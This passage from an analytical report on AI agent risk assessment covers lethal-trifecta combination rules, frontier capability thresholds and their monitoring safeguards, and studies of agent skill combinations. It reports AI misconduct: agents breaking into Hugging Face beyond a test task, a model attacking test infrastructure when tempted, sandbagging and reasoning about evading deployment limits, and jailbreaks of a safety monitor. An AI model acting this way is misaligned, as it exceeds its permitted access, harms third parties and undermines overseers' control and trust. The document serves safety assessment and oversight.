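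The exploitation question would also need to change. A new agent has no history of attacks, and answering "none" would make the lack of a record look reassuring. The middle answer applies whenever a well-known attack method exists, and prompt injection arguably qualifies for every agent that reads text from strangers. Nearly all agents would then get the same answer, so the question would not help the assessor tell them apart.

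CISA's definition of technical impact would transfer better. A flaw that gives an attacker a small random chance of total control counts as partial only if the attacker "cannot reasonably make enough attempts" to succeed. This is a sensible way to give credit to a model that resists prompt injection. A 0.2% success rate might count as partial impact when each attempt requires phoning an employee, but not when an attacker can send thousands of emails unnoticed.

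People in different roles would need different trees. SSVC has separate versions for suppliers, who create patches, and deployers, who install them. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that separate versions work less well when roles overlap, and that analysts may interpret the questions differently. Roles often overlap in agent deployments. A company that builds an assistant on a vendor's platform chooses its tools and data, but depends on the vendor for the model and for what the display will load.

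The tree could be small. An assessor could ask whether each of the three conditions is present and then whether independent tests show that a control blocks the leak. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths, few enough for a security team to discuss each one and write down why it leads to approval, restriction or refusal. Good logging could still affect how the team ranks approved agents, but it could not move an agent to a different path.

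## Capability thresholds in frontier safety policies

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, already use something close to a decision tree. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require the company to put certain safeguards in place. The policies apply to a model before any customer builds an agent on it, and they address much larger harms than a leaked mailbox. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy at least several hundred billion dollars.

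### How one threshold triggers safeguards

OpenAI tracks three categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The version of April 2025, which still applied in September 2026, attaches these requirements:

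| Threshold | Ability that triggers it | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Secure the model; add safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| High, cybersecurity | Automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model; add safeguards against misuse before outside release; add safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
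| High, self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable research engineer | Secure the model |
| Critical, any category | Creates a new kind of threat, for example by designing a dangerous new pathogen with an expert | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Misalignment here means the model does something its developer did not intend, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. Misuse means a person uses the model to do harm.

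Crossing a single threshold is enough to trigger its requirements, even if a model's results in other categories are weak. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra fell short of the levels associated with Critical on three tests of biological prediction and design, and that it scored 78% on a test of debugging research experiments, below the level for High in self-improvement. If OpenAI instead averaged the categories, with 0 points for below High, 1 for High and 2 for Critical, a model with 2 for cybersecurity, 1 for biology and 0 for self-improvement would average 1. It would count as High and avoid the Critical requirements.

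Good safeguards can still offset a dangerous ability. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. Similarly, Meta's Agents Rule of Two lets an agent keep all three properties under supervision. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if another company has already released an equally dangerous system, provided that OpenAI remains more protective than that company.

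The threshold therefore determines whether OpenAI needs safeguards, but does little to specify how well they must work. Stein-Perlman complains that the framework sets no level of assurance, since "sufficiently minimize" could describe almost any standard. For example, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with High-level cyber safeguards, including an automated monitor. Testers hired to attack the monitor found six universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard on every one of a set of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that these jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch, because other layers of defence would remain and it could fix the gaps later.

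### Triggers that need several abilities

Some thresholds can be met by any one of several abilities, while others require a combination. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are of the first kind. A model meets the High threshold if it can automate either complete attacks or the discovery of flaws. It meets the Critical threshold if it can develop working exploits, without human help, for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

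OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements, uses combinations of abilities to assess the risk of losing control of a model. To reach the second of three tiers, a model must both perform about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

Earlier policies from two other developers also contained both kinds of trigger. As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had separate thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, and crossing either one called for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had a threshold for deceptive behaviour that combined situational awareness (the model's ability to work out and use details of its own deployment) with stealth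 (its ability to get around basic oversight). A model reached that threshold if Google could not rule out that, without extra monitoring, the model would significantly undermine human control. Both companies have since revised their policies.

A rule based on a combination of abilities can be stricter or looser than the rule it replaces. Flagging every agent that has the lethal trifecta is stricter than relying on an average score that would have passed some of them. But adding a second condition to a threshold that one ability could already trigger makes the policy looser. Suppose a company trains ten models, of which six have dangerous cyber abilities, four can act alone for long periods, and three can do both. A threshold on cyber ability alone triggers safeguards for six models. Requiring both abilities triggers them for three, and requiring either one triggers them for seven. Requiring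 both never covers more models than requiring one of them alone, because every model with both abilities also has each one separately.

### Three tests for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

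OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill:

- **Capture the flag:** The model breaks into prepared systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used only challenges that it rated as professional level.
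- **Cyber Range:** The model attacks a simulated network in several steps. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.
- **CVE-Bench:** The model looks for real flaws in web applications and exploits them, without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each and measured how often a single attempt succeeded.

The new model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture the flag. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%, and passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, up from 8. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests.

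OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the operational consistency required for the High capability threshold. It may have based that judgement on CVE-Bench, the test it associates with consistency, but GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differed there by only about three runs out of 102. The larger improvement was on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex worked out how to attack a modified server program without the hints that earlier models had needed, and completed an attack over unreliable communication channels.

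OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The tests are easier than real attacks in several ways. Capture-the-flag challenges follow set paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which requires planning a long attack under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, so in practice passing the three tests was enough to trigger the safeguards.

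These tests have a weakness that the precaution does not fix. A model can meet the definition of High by either of two routes, but OpenAI required it to pass all the tests. A model that is excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but cannot sustain a long attack would meet the definition by the second route, yet it could fail Cyber Range, and OpenAI would conclude that it was not High. OpenAI's defence is that every severe incident it studied required all three skills. But a human team could supply the skills that the model lacks, so requiring all three from the model could miss a real increase in risk.

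### The dispute over long-range autonomy

OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about the other safeguards in the cybersecurity row, which protect against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale.

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every large internal deployment of a High cyber model required these safeguards. The company had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in a later version. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

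In OpenAI's framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass sandboxes or monitoring might undermine the company's control over all other risks. The next column lists the required safeguards but does not mention this condition. A separate table on long-range autonomy lists a "potential response", which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. This could be an additional requirement or a description of the same one.

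The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI denied this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, rejected the company's explanation and said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

Although the critics' reading fits the column of requirements better, the wording was ambiguous. The best evidence of this predates the dispute. In April 2025, ten months before the launch, Stein-Perlman wrote that High cyber ability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but noted that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. He is a harsh critic of OpenAI and had no reason to invent an excuse for it. The ambiguity doesn't settle which reading should have governed the launch. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that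 drafted it, and OpenAI both wrote the framework and chose the reading that required less of the company.

Under the critics' reading, OpenAI would have had to strengthen its internal safeguards or limit its internal use of the model. It was already monitoring its staff's use of the model for coding, but only by reviewing the activity afterwards. It acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way a report on internal safeguards would require.

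OpenAI's reading makes sense as a description of the threat. To sabotage a company's research, a model would probably have to get past security controls and pursue a plan for a long time without help. A model that can only get past the controls may cause an incident but is unlikely to sustain a campaign. The lethal trifecta depends on a combination for the same reason.

The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy is weak. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well agents complete tasks on a command line. Scores on short technical tasks don't prove whether a model can run a long operation.

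Other evidence in the same system card pointed towards autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, and recorded cases in which the model reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model may have underperformed deliberately.

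The definitions also overlap. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating complete attacks, and long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model can automate complete attacks. Long-range autonomy may require more, such as tricking people when the plan calls for it, but a company that cannot rule out automated attacks has little basis for confidence that the model can't act alone.

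### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which models turn known flaws into working exploits. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High in cybersecurity, and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

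Safeguards against misalignment should prevent harm like this incident. The models went beyond their task while working inside OpenAI, and no malicious customer asked for the attack. OpenAI later built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards the company then used for customers would have prevented the incident. If so, the main gap was in how OpenAI protected its internal testing.

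This strengthens the critics' case, but it doesn't show that their stricter reading of the framework would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the main training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model could use tools. The disputed requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include cybersecurity tests, so a company could have followed the stricter reading and still left that gap.

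The incident also raises doubts about proxy tests for autonomy. Sol was a later and stronger model than GPT-5.3-Codex, so its behaviour does not show what the earlier model could do. But the same month, OpenAI reported that its existing deployment tests had missed unwanted behaviour in another internal model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. The company found the problems through limited, monitored use, paused access, and then wrote new tests based on what it had seen. In both cases, OpenAI learned about a risk from long autonomous work by watching models do it or by dealing with the consequences.

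OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for the work it covers. These requirements depend on a model's general capability and its use of tools, so OpenAI no longer has to establish long-range autonomy before they apply.

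### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

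In February, the same kind of doubt had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. If OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical in August, the framework would have required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, it slowed development while it put safeguards in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this step as required by the framework. OpenAI continued some training and testing that met the new security requirements.

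OpenAI's framework left the Critical safeguards unspecified, as Stein-Perlman had pointed out in 2025. OpenAI therefore had to define them when it already had a model that might require them and was losing money with every week of delay. It could reasonably argue that it had to keep running Astra to find out what the model could do, and that strict isolation served much of the purpose of a halt. On August 28, it restarted its largest paused training run, which was for future versions of Astra.

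Four days later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's experts had given Astra a goal and the target's source code, then supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that took control outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which it did successfully after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

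The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first route to Critical requires exploits in "many" well-defended critical systems, so an assessor who required proof of every word could have declined to conclude that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI chose to err on the side of caution and concluded that it did.

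Before releasing Astra on September 3, OpenAI put safeguards in place against both misuse and misalignment. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards even for internal use because of Astra's cyber abilities combined with its "ability to act autonomously". OpenAI didn't need to mention autonomy, because a Critical ability alone is enough to require safeguards during development. The wording suggests that the company still read the rule as having two parts. This time it had much better evidence of autonomy, since its experts had watched Astra work alone for more than a day.

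### Who has to prove that a condition is absent?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the model's cyber ability and long-range autonomy were both uncertain. The table shows how three possible rules for internal safeguards would have worked, depending on how OpenAI handled that uncertainty.

| Rule for requiring safeguards | Both doubtful abilities count as present | Both count as absent | Only cyber ability counts as present |
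|---|---|---|---|
| High cyber ability alone | Required | Not required | Required |
| Either ability | Required | Not required | Required |
| Both abilities | Required | Not required | Not required |

If OpenAI had treated both doubts the same way, the choice between "and" and "or" would have made no difference. Under the critics' preferred rule (first row), the safeguards were required once OpenAI counted the doubtful cyber ability as present. OpenAI combined the rule in the last row with the last column, which was the only way to count the cyber ability as present and still avoid the safeguards. The dispute is therefore mainly about who has to prove that the second condition is absent.

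In most other situations, when OpenAI is unsure whether a condition is met, it assumes that it is. In some biology tests, it scores refusals as correct answers so that they don't lower the estimate of a model's ability. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the framework allows the company to use a high estimate of the model's true ability. Since the Hugging Face incident, staff have been expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Frontier Governance Framework also mentions that OpenAI has treated thresholds as crossed when it could not rule that out, but this describes past practice and does not commit the company to do the same for every condition in a combination.

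There is a good argument against always treating a capability as present when evaluators are unsure. If nobody has a reliable test for long-range autonomy, they will be unsure about every capable model, and the second condition will never exempt one. The policy would then work like a threshold on cyber ability alone, and OpenAI would pay for monitoring, a serious expense at around 20% of the computing cost, even where the combined threat does not exist.

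But the developer is in the best position to find out whether a model has a capability, because it can run the model for days and watch how its own staff use it. If an uncertain capability is treated as absent, the developer saves money as long as it has no good test, which gives it a reason not to build one. Treating the capability as present gives the developer a reason to build a reliable test, so that it can avoid unnecessary safeguards. Unneeded monitoring wastes computing power, but a missing safeguard could do more harm by letting a model break into another company before anyone notices.

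A developer should have to show that a condition is absent before relying on its absence, but the required proof has to be attainable. The developer could name a test and a passing score in advance, and let outsiders check that the test detects the ability in models known to have it. This check matters because a negative result on a weak test is only limited evidence of absence. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has long-range autonomy, and a proxy test detects it in half of the models that have it, with no false alarms. If the model shows no sign of autonomy on the test, the chance that it has the ability is still about 18%.

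Outside assessors could make such evidence easier to trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This addresses the worry that OpenAI judges its own evidence, but doesn't by itself change who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive.

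The same question comes up when an assessor checks an agent for the lethal trifecta. The agent passes if any one condition is absent, so its developer benefits if unchecked conditions are counted as absent. An assessor who couldn't confirm that every image site Superhuman AI permitted was safe should have recorded the outbound channel as unknown and counted it as present. Showing that a condition is absent is easier than proving that a model lacks long-range autonomy, because a developer can remove a tool or block a network connection and test that the block works.

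### Pacing development by one measure

AI labs could avoid disputes over combinations of capabilities by agreeing on a series of limits on a single measure of general ability, such as perplexity. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word or piece of a word that actually comes next, then over N of them

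perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words.

Limits on perplexity would put the burden of proof on the developer, since a lab could not justify exceeding one by citing a lack of evidence of danger. They would also leave less room to dispute whether a model had crossed a limit, provided the labs agreed on the test text. Perplexity is easy to measure, unlike long-range autonomy, but it is a less direct sign of danger.

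Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a dangerous ability just as an averaged risk score can. Suppose 1% of the test text is about exploiting software flaws, and a new model raises the probability it assigns to each correct next word in that text from 0.1 to 0.5. If its other predictions stay the same, its perplexity falls by only 1.6%. A model that assigned 1.6% more probability to every correct word would show the same fall, though it might not be meaningfully better at hacking.

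A perplexity limit could also lead labs to use more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at using tools and completing long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while building a more capable agent. Labs could still use the limit to decide when to run more demanding tests, but they would need separate thresholds for cyber ability and autonomy to decide which safeguards a model requires.

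## How many flagged combinations are real risks

A rule that flags dangerous combinations will also flag some agents that are safe, and each mistake costs a developer a feature or a reviewer an afternoon. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real risks. Recall is the share of real risks that the rule flags. Suppose a rule checks 1,000 agents, 50 of which are real risks:

| | Real risk | Not a real risk | Total |
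|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%, and recall is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of safe agents that the rule flags, is 160 ÷ 950, or 17%. This rate can look reassuring even when most flags are wrong, and here four in five are.

An assessor who refuses all 200 flagged agents turns away 160 safe ones. If a flag only triggers a closer review, the same precision may be acceptable, because reviewers find 40 of the 50 real risks by examining a fifth of the agents.

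Both figures depend on what counts as a real risk. A flagged combination might count if an expert judges that it is present and could plausibly cause harm, if a model carries out the harmful act in a test, or if an attacker exploits it. Most of the evidence on precision uses expert judgement, which is the easiest of the three to collect.

### Pairs of harmless skills

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested combination rules on agent skills to see whether two skills that each look safe can become dangerous when a user installs both. Their framework, SkillReact (unrelated to the SkillTester tool described earlier), assumes that an agent can use the capabilities of all its installed skills in one session, so if one skill reads files and another contacts the network, the agent can do both.

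The team downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. SkillReact searched their code and descriptions for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, contacting the network, accessing credentials and starting other programs. It then looked for ten forbidden combinations of two or three capabilities. In 869 skills, it found a forbidden combination within the single skill. The other 651 passed, and they form

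651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575 pairs

SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%. In 72% of the flagged pairs, one skill read files and the other contacted the network. An expense tracker and a messaging tool could match that combination without either being suspicious.

A pair can match several combinations, so the flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. Wang and colleagues drew 20 matches at random for each combination. Two language models from different companies judged each sampled match, and then a person made the final decision. The auditor upheld a match only if the skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible.

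| Combination | Flagged pairs | Upheld, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, contact network | 33,708 | 2 |
| Read environment settings, contact network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Access credentials, contact network | 13,568 | 5 |
| Access credentials, read files, contact network ("lethal trifecta") | 6,996 | 5 |
| Collect system information, contact network | 2,968 | 3 |
| Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
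| Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Contact network, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Access credentials, contact network, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Accept network connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The auditor upheld 39 of the 200 matches. After weighting each combination by how often it occurred, the team estimated that 18.2% of all matches are real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%), or about 14,400 matches. Every risky pair has at least one real match, so on this estimate at most 6.8% of all pairs are risky. SkillReact flagged 22.25%.

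The weighted estimate depends heavily on the first row, which accounts for 43% of all matches. If the auditor had upheld four of that row's 20 audited matches instead of two, the estimate would have risen to 22.5%.

Many of the failures probably occur because SkillReact detects capabilities poorly. Its search for network access matches any web address in a skill's code. Its search for credentials can match a phrase such as "no API keys needed", and 18% of the credential evidence was within 40 characters of a negative word. A Claude model that separately labelled 50 of the skills agreed with SkillReact about file reading barely more often than expected by chance.

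Labeling errors hurt combination rules more because a match is correct only if every label in it is correct. If each label is correct 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a match on two capabilities is correct 64% of the time and a match on three 51% of the time. The 18.2% therefore reflects both the rules and the detector's accuracy. An assessor who opens an agent's list of tools and checks each condition by hand should be more accurate.

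One person did the whole audit and saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The auditor agreed with the models in all 159 cases where the two models agreed, which could mean that the models were right or that their verdicts influenced the auditor. Because the team audited only flagged pairs, the study can't show how many risky pairs SkillReact missed.

### The missing condition in SkillReact's trifecta

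The auditor upheld five of the 20 lethal trifecta matches, or 25%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

The precision figure also describes SkillReact's version of Willison's rule, not the original. SkillReact's version counts private data twice, as credentials and as files, and leaves out untrusted input. Wang and colleagues treat untrusted input as a feature of how an attack arrives, not as a capability that a skill's files reveal. The same file-reading skill may open only its owner's notes on one computer and attachments from strangers on another. Leaving out untrusted input is reasonable for a tool that looks only at skills, but the rule then flags pairs that no attacker's text can reach. An accurate check for untrusted input would have reduced the number of flagged pairs and probably raised the rule's precision.

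The trifecta pattern also flagged no additional pairs. Any pair that can access credentials, read files and contact the network already matches two shorter patterns, "read files, contact network" and "access credentials, contact network", so removing the trifecta from the list would leave the total at 47,075.

The trifecta rule could still help by picking out the worst of the pairs that the shorter rules flag. The auditor upheld five trifecta matches and two matches for reading files and contacting the network, which is some evidence that it does. But if the two combinations were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The auditor also upheld five matches for credentials and network access alone, so the sample provides no evidence that adding file access to that pair improves precision.

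### What models did with flagged skills

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on some of these combinations. In the first round, they described capabilities to three Claude models and prompted them towards a harmful act directly, indirectly or through planted instructions. The models attempted the act in 17 of 81 trials. None of the attempts came from the 27 trials with planted instructions, the ones that resemble prompt injection.

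The second round used the text of real skills. The team chose 13 pairs of skills that together could download, save and run a program, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to download and run a file. The model issued both commands in 36 of 39 trials and only the download command in the other three.

The team then retested three of the pairs, three times each per model, with stricter isolation from the computer's own settings. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands all nine times. Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times and refused once, but it never tried to run the file. Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Six models from other companies, which had no tools and could only write a reply, varied just as much. Three fully complied all nine times, while Qwen3.7-max fully complied in one of nine runs.

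These results show that models differ, but they don't show that the pair of skills caused the behaviour. For that, the team gave the six models the same request with different skills installed, three times per model:

| Skills installed | Complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| First skill of the flagged pair | 12 |
| Second skill of the flagged pair | 11 |
| Unrelated pair | 12 |
| Flagged pair | 11 |

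Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and it was no higher with the flagged pair than with an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can do, while the model determines whether the agent does it.

Assessors have good reason to let the model affect the rating, because the same pair of skills is more worrying with Haiku 4.5 than with Sonnet 4.6. However, users can often switch models in a menu, so an assessor who approves a combination because one model refuses to misuse it should check again whenever the model changes.

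The experiment doesn't show that installing skills makes a model safer. The drop from 17 to 11 is only six replies, and two models switching from complying to refusing in all three runs could account for it. The control also left out Haiku, the Claude model that complied most readily, so its behaviour may not be as independent of the skills as that of the models tested.

The control also doesn't show that the combination is harmless. The six models had no tools, so the test measured only their willingness to comply. The request also came directly from the user, and people often install ordinary software by downloading a file and running it. The lethal trifecta concerns instructions from a stranger, which the team tested much less. Zero successes in 27 trials is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 10.5%. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker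 who can send hundreds of emails.

### Skills that meet all three conditions

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August 2026. A Claude model read all the files in each skill, and an agent then ran nearly every skill in a sandbox. The researchers found that 628 skills, or 10%, met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, including exposure to untrusted input, and that 397 combined credential access with network access.

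Two assessors could apply the same combination rule to the same marketplace and get very different numbers of flags if they use different detectors. SkillReact found network access in 70.5% of its skills, while the Claude model detected it in 31%. The two studies drew different samples, but much of the gap is probably because SkillReact counts any web address in the code as network access.

Pandey and colleagues saw no data leak through the trifecta in these skills. This is weak evidence that the flags are false alarms, because a single session tries only a small part of what a skill can do. Half of the skills showed signs that they could run shell commands, but the team recorded only 518, or 8%, doing so. Also, a theft that depends on planted text won't happen in a session where nobody plants any.

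The study kept malicious intent separate from exposure, its measure of how much harm a skill's abilities could do. The team judged 338 skills, or 5.4%, to be malicious or suspicious. Even if all 338 were among the 628 trifecta skills, they would make up only 54% of them. A low figure would not count against Willison's rule, which is about honest agents that an attacker may hijack. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of bad intent. The team also read a random sample of 140 skills it had judged benign and found no threat that the scan had missed.

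The study doesn't report what share of the flagged skills are real risks because its human reviewers had not finished checking them. When the team scanned 89 skills again, the verdict stayed the same for only 84% of them. The lead authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside group has evaluated it.

Pandey and colleagues recommend using the combinations to decide which skills a person should read. That is a good use for a rule with low precision. If only one in five of the 628 trifecta skills were a real risk, reviewers would find about 126 risky skills by reading a tenth of the collection.

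Reviewers would have to examine the skills' contents, because the authors' declarations are unreliable. A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without asking for confirmation. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. The format also has no entry for access to credentials. A marketplace that applied a combination rule to these lists would miss many combinations, and its records would not show that it had missed them.

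### A flag on 98 agents out of 100

Complete agents meet the three conditions far more often than single skills do. Neelou and colleagues rated 100 agents for the AI Risk Quadrant, using public evidence without attacking the agents, and found that 98 met all three. The two agents that did not were a general assistant and a data engineering agent. In eight of the ten product classes, every agent met all three conditions.

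A flag this common says very little about which agents attackers will exploit. By Bayes' rule,

P(exploited | flagged) = P(flagged | exploited) × P(exploited) ÷ P(flagged)

The first term on the right can't exceed 1, and P(flagged) is 0.98, so the flag can multiply the estimated chance of exploitation by at most 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02. If attackers will exploit ten of the 100 agents, then even if all ten are among the 98 flagged, a flagged agent's chance of being exploited is 10.2%, compared with 10% across all agents.

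The same kind of limit applies to any rule. A rule that flags a tenth of all cases, as the trifecta did among Pandey and colleagues' skills, can multiply the estimate by at most ten. SkillReact flagged 22.25% of pairs, so its limit is about 4.5. A rule reaches its limit only if it flags every real risk.

The warning may still be correct for all 98 agents, and the rule remains useful to a developer deciding what to remove from a design. It is also very useful to a buyer who could manage with one of the other two agents, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the 98.

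The 98% figure may also be too high. Neelou and colleagues define the third condition in one place as outbound action and in another as the ability to execute tools, which is broader. An agent that runs calculations in a sealed sandbox executes tools but can't send anything out. They attribute the lower scores of some conversational bots to a missing condition, but by their own count every agent in that class meets all three.

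Grading the conditions would make the flag more informative, but only if higher scores go with more exploitation. If the assessor flagged only agents that score at least 7 on all three conditions, the rule might flag 30 of the 100 agents, and its limit would rise to 3.3.

Neelou and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent executes tools and whether it does so in a sandbox. They report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. But blast radius is their own rating of how much damage a hijacked agent could do, so the finding shows that two parts of their assessment are correlated. It doesn't test whether attackers more often exploit agents that execute tools.

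### Combination rules for Android apps

Android security researchers had the same problem more than a decade earlier. Android showed users the permissions an app wanted before they installed it. *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps* (Peng, Gates and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2010 study by Felt and others of 956 apps, in which 93% of the free apps and 82% of the paid ones asked for at least one permission that Android classed as dangerous. Felt's team expected warnings about apps that could access both personal information and the internet to fail, because almost every app that could read personal information could also reach the internet. That combination is close to private data plus an outbound channel.

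Kirin, a system Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel published in 2009, used nine narrower rules. They flagged apps that requested certain permissions or combinations of them, such as the permissions to write and send text messages. Peng and colleagues tested Kirin and several scoring methods on 378 known malicious apps and 157,856 apps from Google's store. They merged near-identical store apps from the same developer, which left 71,331, and assumed nearly all of these were harmless.

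Kirin caught close to 39% of the malware and flagged 4% of the store's apps. Its precision in practice would depend on how common malware is. These figures are for 100,000 apps:

| Share of apps that are malware | Malware flagged | Harmless apps flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 3,996 | 1% |
| 1% | 390 | 3,960 | 9% |
| 10% | 3,900 | 3,600 | 52% |

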